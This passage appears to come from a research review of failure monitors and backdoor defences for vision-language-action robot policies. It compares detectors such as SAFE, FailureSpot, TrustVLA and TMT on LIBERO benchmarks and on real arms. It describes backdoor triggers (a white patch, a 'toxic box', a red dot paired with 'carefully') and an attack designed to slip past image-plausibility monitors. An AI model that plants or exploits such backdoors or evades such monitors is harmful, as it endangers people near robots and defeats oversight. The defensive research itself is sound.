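| Actions | FIPER, action part | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Latent vectors | FAIL-Detect | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Latent vectors, with failed runs for training | SAFE, better version | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Task progress, estimated from latent vectors | Progress probe | 0.91 | 0.90 |

FIPER's image part and FAIL-Detect both learn what normal runs look like, and both did much worse on new tasks. A new task looks unfamiliar to them even when the robot does it well. The same shifting-baseline problem affects drift detectors.

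Some policies predict future images, which a runtime monitor could also use as a signal. But a monitor that checks only whether those images look plausible could miss an attack that shifts the actions and leaves the predicted images unchanged. One attack in *BadWAM* was designed to do this.

### A threshold from successful runs

A failure score may rise briefly in good runs too, for instance when the gripper touches the tin. SAFE and several of its successors therefore let the alarm threshold vary over time and set it by *conformal prediction*, which needs only successful runs:

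1. Average the failure scores of a set of successful runs at each step. This gives a curve $\mu_t$.
2. For each run in another set of successful runs, find the largest amount by which its score ever rises above this curve.
3. Choose a margin $q_\alpha$ that only a small share of these amounts exceed.
4. In use, raise an alarm as soon as the score is above $\mu_t + q_\alpha$.

Suppose the second set has 19 runs and the acceptable false-alarm rate, $\alpha$, is 10%. The margin is then the second-largest of the 19 amounts. A new successful run of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the chance that its amount exceeds the margin is at most 2 in 20, or 10%. This limit applies to the whole run, however many steps it has.

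The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector with random scores would satisfy it while missing most failures. The permitted false-alarm rate can also be high. Park and colleagues average their main results over $\alpha$ values of 15%, 20% and 25%, so up to a quarter of successful runs could trigger an alarm at the loosest setting.

A threshold that depends on the step number also relies on runs proceeding at similar speeds. In a task with drawers, step 100 might fall during the first grasp in one run and the third in another. Seligmann and colleagues chose a constant threshold because the length of their real runs varied too much.

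The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, and a corrupted camera may make them differ. For example, blur could raise the failure score in runs that would have succeeded. Rajaprakash and colleagues tested SAFE on a real arm with clutter, new objects and different lighting. They measured its performance with the *F1 score*, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures that the detector catches. With π0, SAFE scored 0.41 on average. A detector that raised an alarm in every run would have scored 0.73, because most runs failed.

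*SAFECAST* adds runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions to both the training and the calibration data. This raised the score to 0.54, still below 0.73. With π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for constant alarms. Constant alarms get a high F1 when failures are common, but these results are still a reason not to rely on a threshold from clean runs when the camera image may be corrupted.

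### Alarm time compared with the start of the failure

Many studies report alarm time as a share of the whole run, which doesn't show how long the failure had been under way. For *FailureSpot*, Ma and colleagues watched 1,500 LIBERO-10 runs frame by frame, 500 for each of three policies. They marked when the robot first clearly deviated from its task, for instance by missing the object, getting stuck or moving aimlessly. If the robot later recovered and finished the task, they also marked the recovery.

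To limit the labelling needed, they first trained a detector to predict rough scores calculated from the actions. They then trained it further on frame-by-frame labels for the runs where it was least certain, which made up 15% of the runs on the three training tasks. Like SAFE, the detector uses latent vectors.

On new tasks, the better version for each policy separated failing from normal moments with an AUROC of 0.91 for π0, 0.86 for π0-FAST and 0.67 for OpenVLA, compared with 0.77, 0.82 and 0.68 for the best version of SAFE. The detailed labels therefore helped a lot with π0 but not with OpenVLA.

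At the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, the average alarm came before the average labelled start of the failure, but some alarms may still have been late. For example, if two runs both start to fail at step 100 and the alarms come at steps 20 and 160, the average alarm is at step 90. One of these alarms is 60 steps late, and the other may have nothing to do with the failure. In two example runs, however, the score rose sharply just before the labelled start.

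The labelled start of a gradual failure is probably late, because an observer can see the gripper miss the tin but would hardly notice that it was 5 mm off course 20 steps earlier. An alarm just before the labelled start could therefore come well after the path left the range of clean runs. Seligmann and colleagues avoided such labels, arguing that any single point of failure is arbitrary when a policy can retry.

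The main results of *FailureSpot*, *VLA-FAIL*, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* and *Progress Probes P²* pool gradual and abrupt failures, so they can't show which kind is harder to detect. *FailureSpot* comes closest to providing the data needed to compare them. With its labels and the recorded gripper paths, one could group the failures by how suddenly the path diverged and calculate the detection delay for each group.

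### Finding a trigger and painting over it

Backdoor attacks allow a more direct test because the researcher knows when the trigger appears. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that looks for the trigger's effect inside the network, then removes the trigger from the image.

The defence starts from a measure of uncertainty. At each layer of the VLA, it passes the vector for each image patch through the part of the model that normally chooses the next word. This produces a score for every entry in the model's vocabulary. The exponential of each score counts as evidence for that entry. If the vocabulary has $V$ entries and the total evidence is $E$, then

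$$\text{uncertainty} = \frac{V}{E + 2V}$$

The uncertainty is 0.5 with no evidence and 0.1 when $E = 8V$. Fu and colleagues only compare this number with clean runs and don't treat it as a real probability.

In clean runs, the uncertainty differs between parts of the scene. When a trigger is in view, the uncertainty becomes almost uniform in the late layers, but its spread in the earliest layer is unusually large. The detector combines these two signs with a measure of how evidence builds up through the layers, and flags an image when the total is above the range for clean runs.

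The repair then works as follows:

1. Find image patches that receive much more attention in the late layers than in the network as a whole.
2. Group them into small candidate regions of at most 16 patches, about 6% of the image.
3. Cover each candidate in turn and recalculate the detector's score.
4. If covering a small region brings the score back to normal, fill that region in from its surroundings and give the repaired image to the policy.
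5. If no region does, switch to a safe fallback instead of attempting a repair.

The third step matters because a network also attends to legitimate objects such as the tin. Covering the tin should not make a trigger's effect disappear.

On the four LIBERO suites, the defence cut the average loss of success caused by *BadVLA* triggers from 100% to 7.0%. Compressing the image or adding noise had no effect. The detector flagged 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs and none of 2,000 clean ones.

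The defence also worked on a real arm controlled by π0.5, with a purple block as the trigger. In 30 attempts at each of two tasks, the trigger cut the successes to one. With the defence, the robot succeeded 15 and 24 times, compared with 17 and 28 times when no trigger was present.

### One detector against three backdoors

*TrustVLA* relies on the trigger being small and visible and causing a particular change inside the network. *TMT* (2026) tests a broader detector on three attacks with very different effects. BadVLA uses a white patch to disrupt the task. GoBA places a "toxic box" in the scene and makes the robot fetch it. DropVLA makes the gripper open when a red dot is in view and the instruction contains the word "carefully".

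The detector has two parts, either of which can raise an alarm. Both are trained only on runs without a trigger. One learns the normal structure of the vectors that enter the main part of the VLA and measures how far each new set departs from it. The other learns to predict how the vectors change from one layer to the next, and a large prediction error suggests that the network is processing the image in an unusual way.

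The researchers trained the detector on three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on the other seven. A *query* is one request to the policy for a new action chunk. Latency is the number of queries between the trigger appearing and the alarm. The last column shows the detection rate when the training data included all the tasks.

| Attack | Triggered runs detected | Clean runs rejected | Average latency | Detected with all tasks in training |
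|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* (disrupts the task) | 100% | 0.57% | 0 queries | 100% |
| GoBA (fetches another object) | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.28 queries | 95.4% |
| DropVLA (opens the gripper) | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 queries | 100% |

Of the three attacks, this detector most easily caught the one whose creators described it as gradual and therefore stealthy. It raised an alarm at the first triggered query, before the arm had carried out any action from that query. The attack with the most abrupt effect had the lowest detection rate and the longest detection delay.

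This doesn't mean that gradual failures are generally easier to detect, because the detector responds to the large latent shift that *BadVLA* builds into the model, whatever the arm does next. The three attacks also differ in their triggers and training. *TMT* calls its comparison post hoc, so choices made after the first results may have influenced it.

How the attacks rank by difficulty of detection also depends on the detector's threshold. On the new tasks, the AUROC for DropVLA was 1.000, so practically every triggered run scored higher than every clean run. A lower threshold could have caught most of the missed runs with few extra false alarms. When the training data included all tasks, the detector caught every DropVLA run, and GoBA became the hardest attack to detect.

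GoBA is also difficult to detect, because the robot approaches, grasps and carries an object smoothly, and only the choice of object is wrong. The part of the detector that examines incoming vectors caught just 0.57% of GoBA runs on new tasks, and nearly all the detections came from the part that predicts changes between layers. That part has an advantage because the system first uses a suspicious run on a familiar task to choose which pair of layers to monitor. The results therefore apply to a robot that has already encountered the trigger once.

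Of the ten existing methods in the comparison, seven caught fewer than 2% of *BadVLA*'s triggered runs on new tasks, while *TrustVLA* and one other also caught all of them. FIPER's AUROC was 0.000, meaning it scored practically every triggered run as more normal than every clean one. This might be related to the unusually uniform state that Fu and colleagues found in triggered networks, since a detector that looks for unfamiliar variety could score that uniformity as normal.

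Another method, Deep SVDD, flagged 42.86% of GoBA runs with no delay, but it also flagged 42.86% of clean runs. That is three sevenths, the rate it would have if it flagged every run of three of the seven tasks and no others.

Even *TMT*'s 8.57% false-positive rate would stop too many clean runs if triggers were rare. If one run in a thousand contained a GoBA trigger, the detector would stop about 86 clean runs for every triggered run it encountered.

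The researchers used an eggplant as the GoBA trigger on a real arm controlled by π0.5. When told to put a carrot in a pot, the robot picked up a knife instead. They trained the *TMT* detector on two tasks and tested it on two others, with 30 runs per task. It caught every triggered run and rejected no clean ones, but so did RND, a much simpler method that had caught only 0.57% of GoBA runs in simulation. The real-robot test was apparently easier, so it provides little evidence of how well *TMT* would handle harder cases on a physical robot.

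### Whether the alarm leaves time to recover

In *Beyond Patch Removal*, the share of LIBERO-Long runs that could still succeed fell from 77.9% to 36.2% when the patch stayed for 40 steps after it began to affect the actions. If the policy in *TMT* executes eight actions per query, as OpenVLA-OFT normally does, the average detection latency is zero steps for BadVLA, about 2 for GoBA and about 45 for DropVLA. By this comparison, the alarms for BadVLA and GoBA come early enough to save most recoverable runs, but the alarm for DropVLA comes too late for many.

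The comparison is rough because the attacks differ and the two studies count from different events. *TMT* counts from when the trigger appears, while *Beyond Patch Removal* counts from the first lasting change in the actions, which could come dozens of steps after the patch appeared. *TMT*'s averages also leave out runs without an alarm, which for DropVLA make up more than a quarter of the triggered runs.

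The usefulness of a late alarm also depends on the type of failure. If the gripper opens while it is carrying the soup tin, the tin falls at once, and an alarm 45 steps later can only stop the robot from carrying on without it. With a slow drift of 0.5 mm per step, the gripper would be about 22 mm off course after the same delay, just past the 20 mm that the grasp tolerates. But if the arm was still on its way to the tin, a policy with a clean image might steer it back.

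Detectors of ordinary failures have more trouble meeting such a deadline. When inconsistency rises and stays high, the smoothed score in *VLA-FAIL* takes seven new plans to register half the rise, or 35 steps for a policy that replans every five. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, the progress probe raised its alarm after 60% of the run on average, and one version of SAFE after 53%. In a full 520-step LIBERO-Long run, those points would be steps 312 and 276. These averages don't show when the failures began, so we can't tell from them whether the alarms came too late.

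STAC was accurate but slow. With the policy X-VLA on LIBERO-Plus, it separated failed from successful runs almost perfectly, and better than *VLA-FAIL* did. But it scored worse on Seligmann and colleagues' measure of alarm time, with 0.31 compared to 0.18 for *VLA-FAIL*. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and counts a missed failure as 1.

Detecting a problem quickly doesn't guarantee that the robot will recover either. On LIBERO-10, *TrustVLA* detected the *BadVLA* trigger in all 500 runs, yet the robot completed the task in only 84.0% of them, compared with 92.8% without a trigger. Fu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to errors in locating the trigger and repairing the image.
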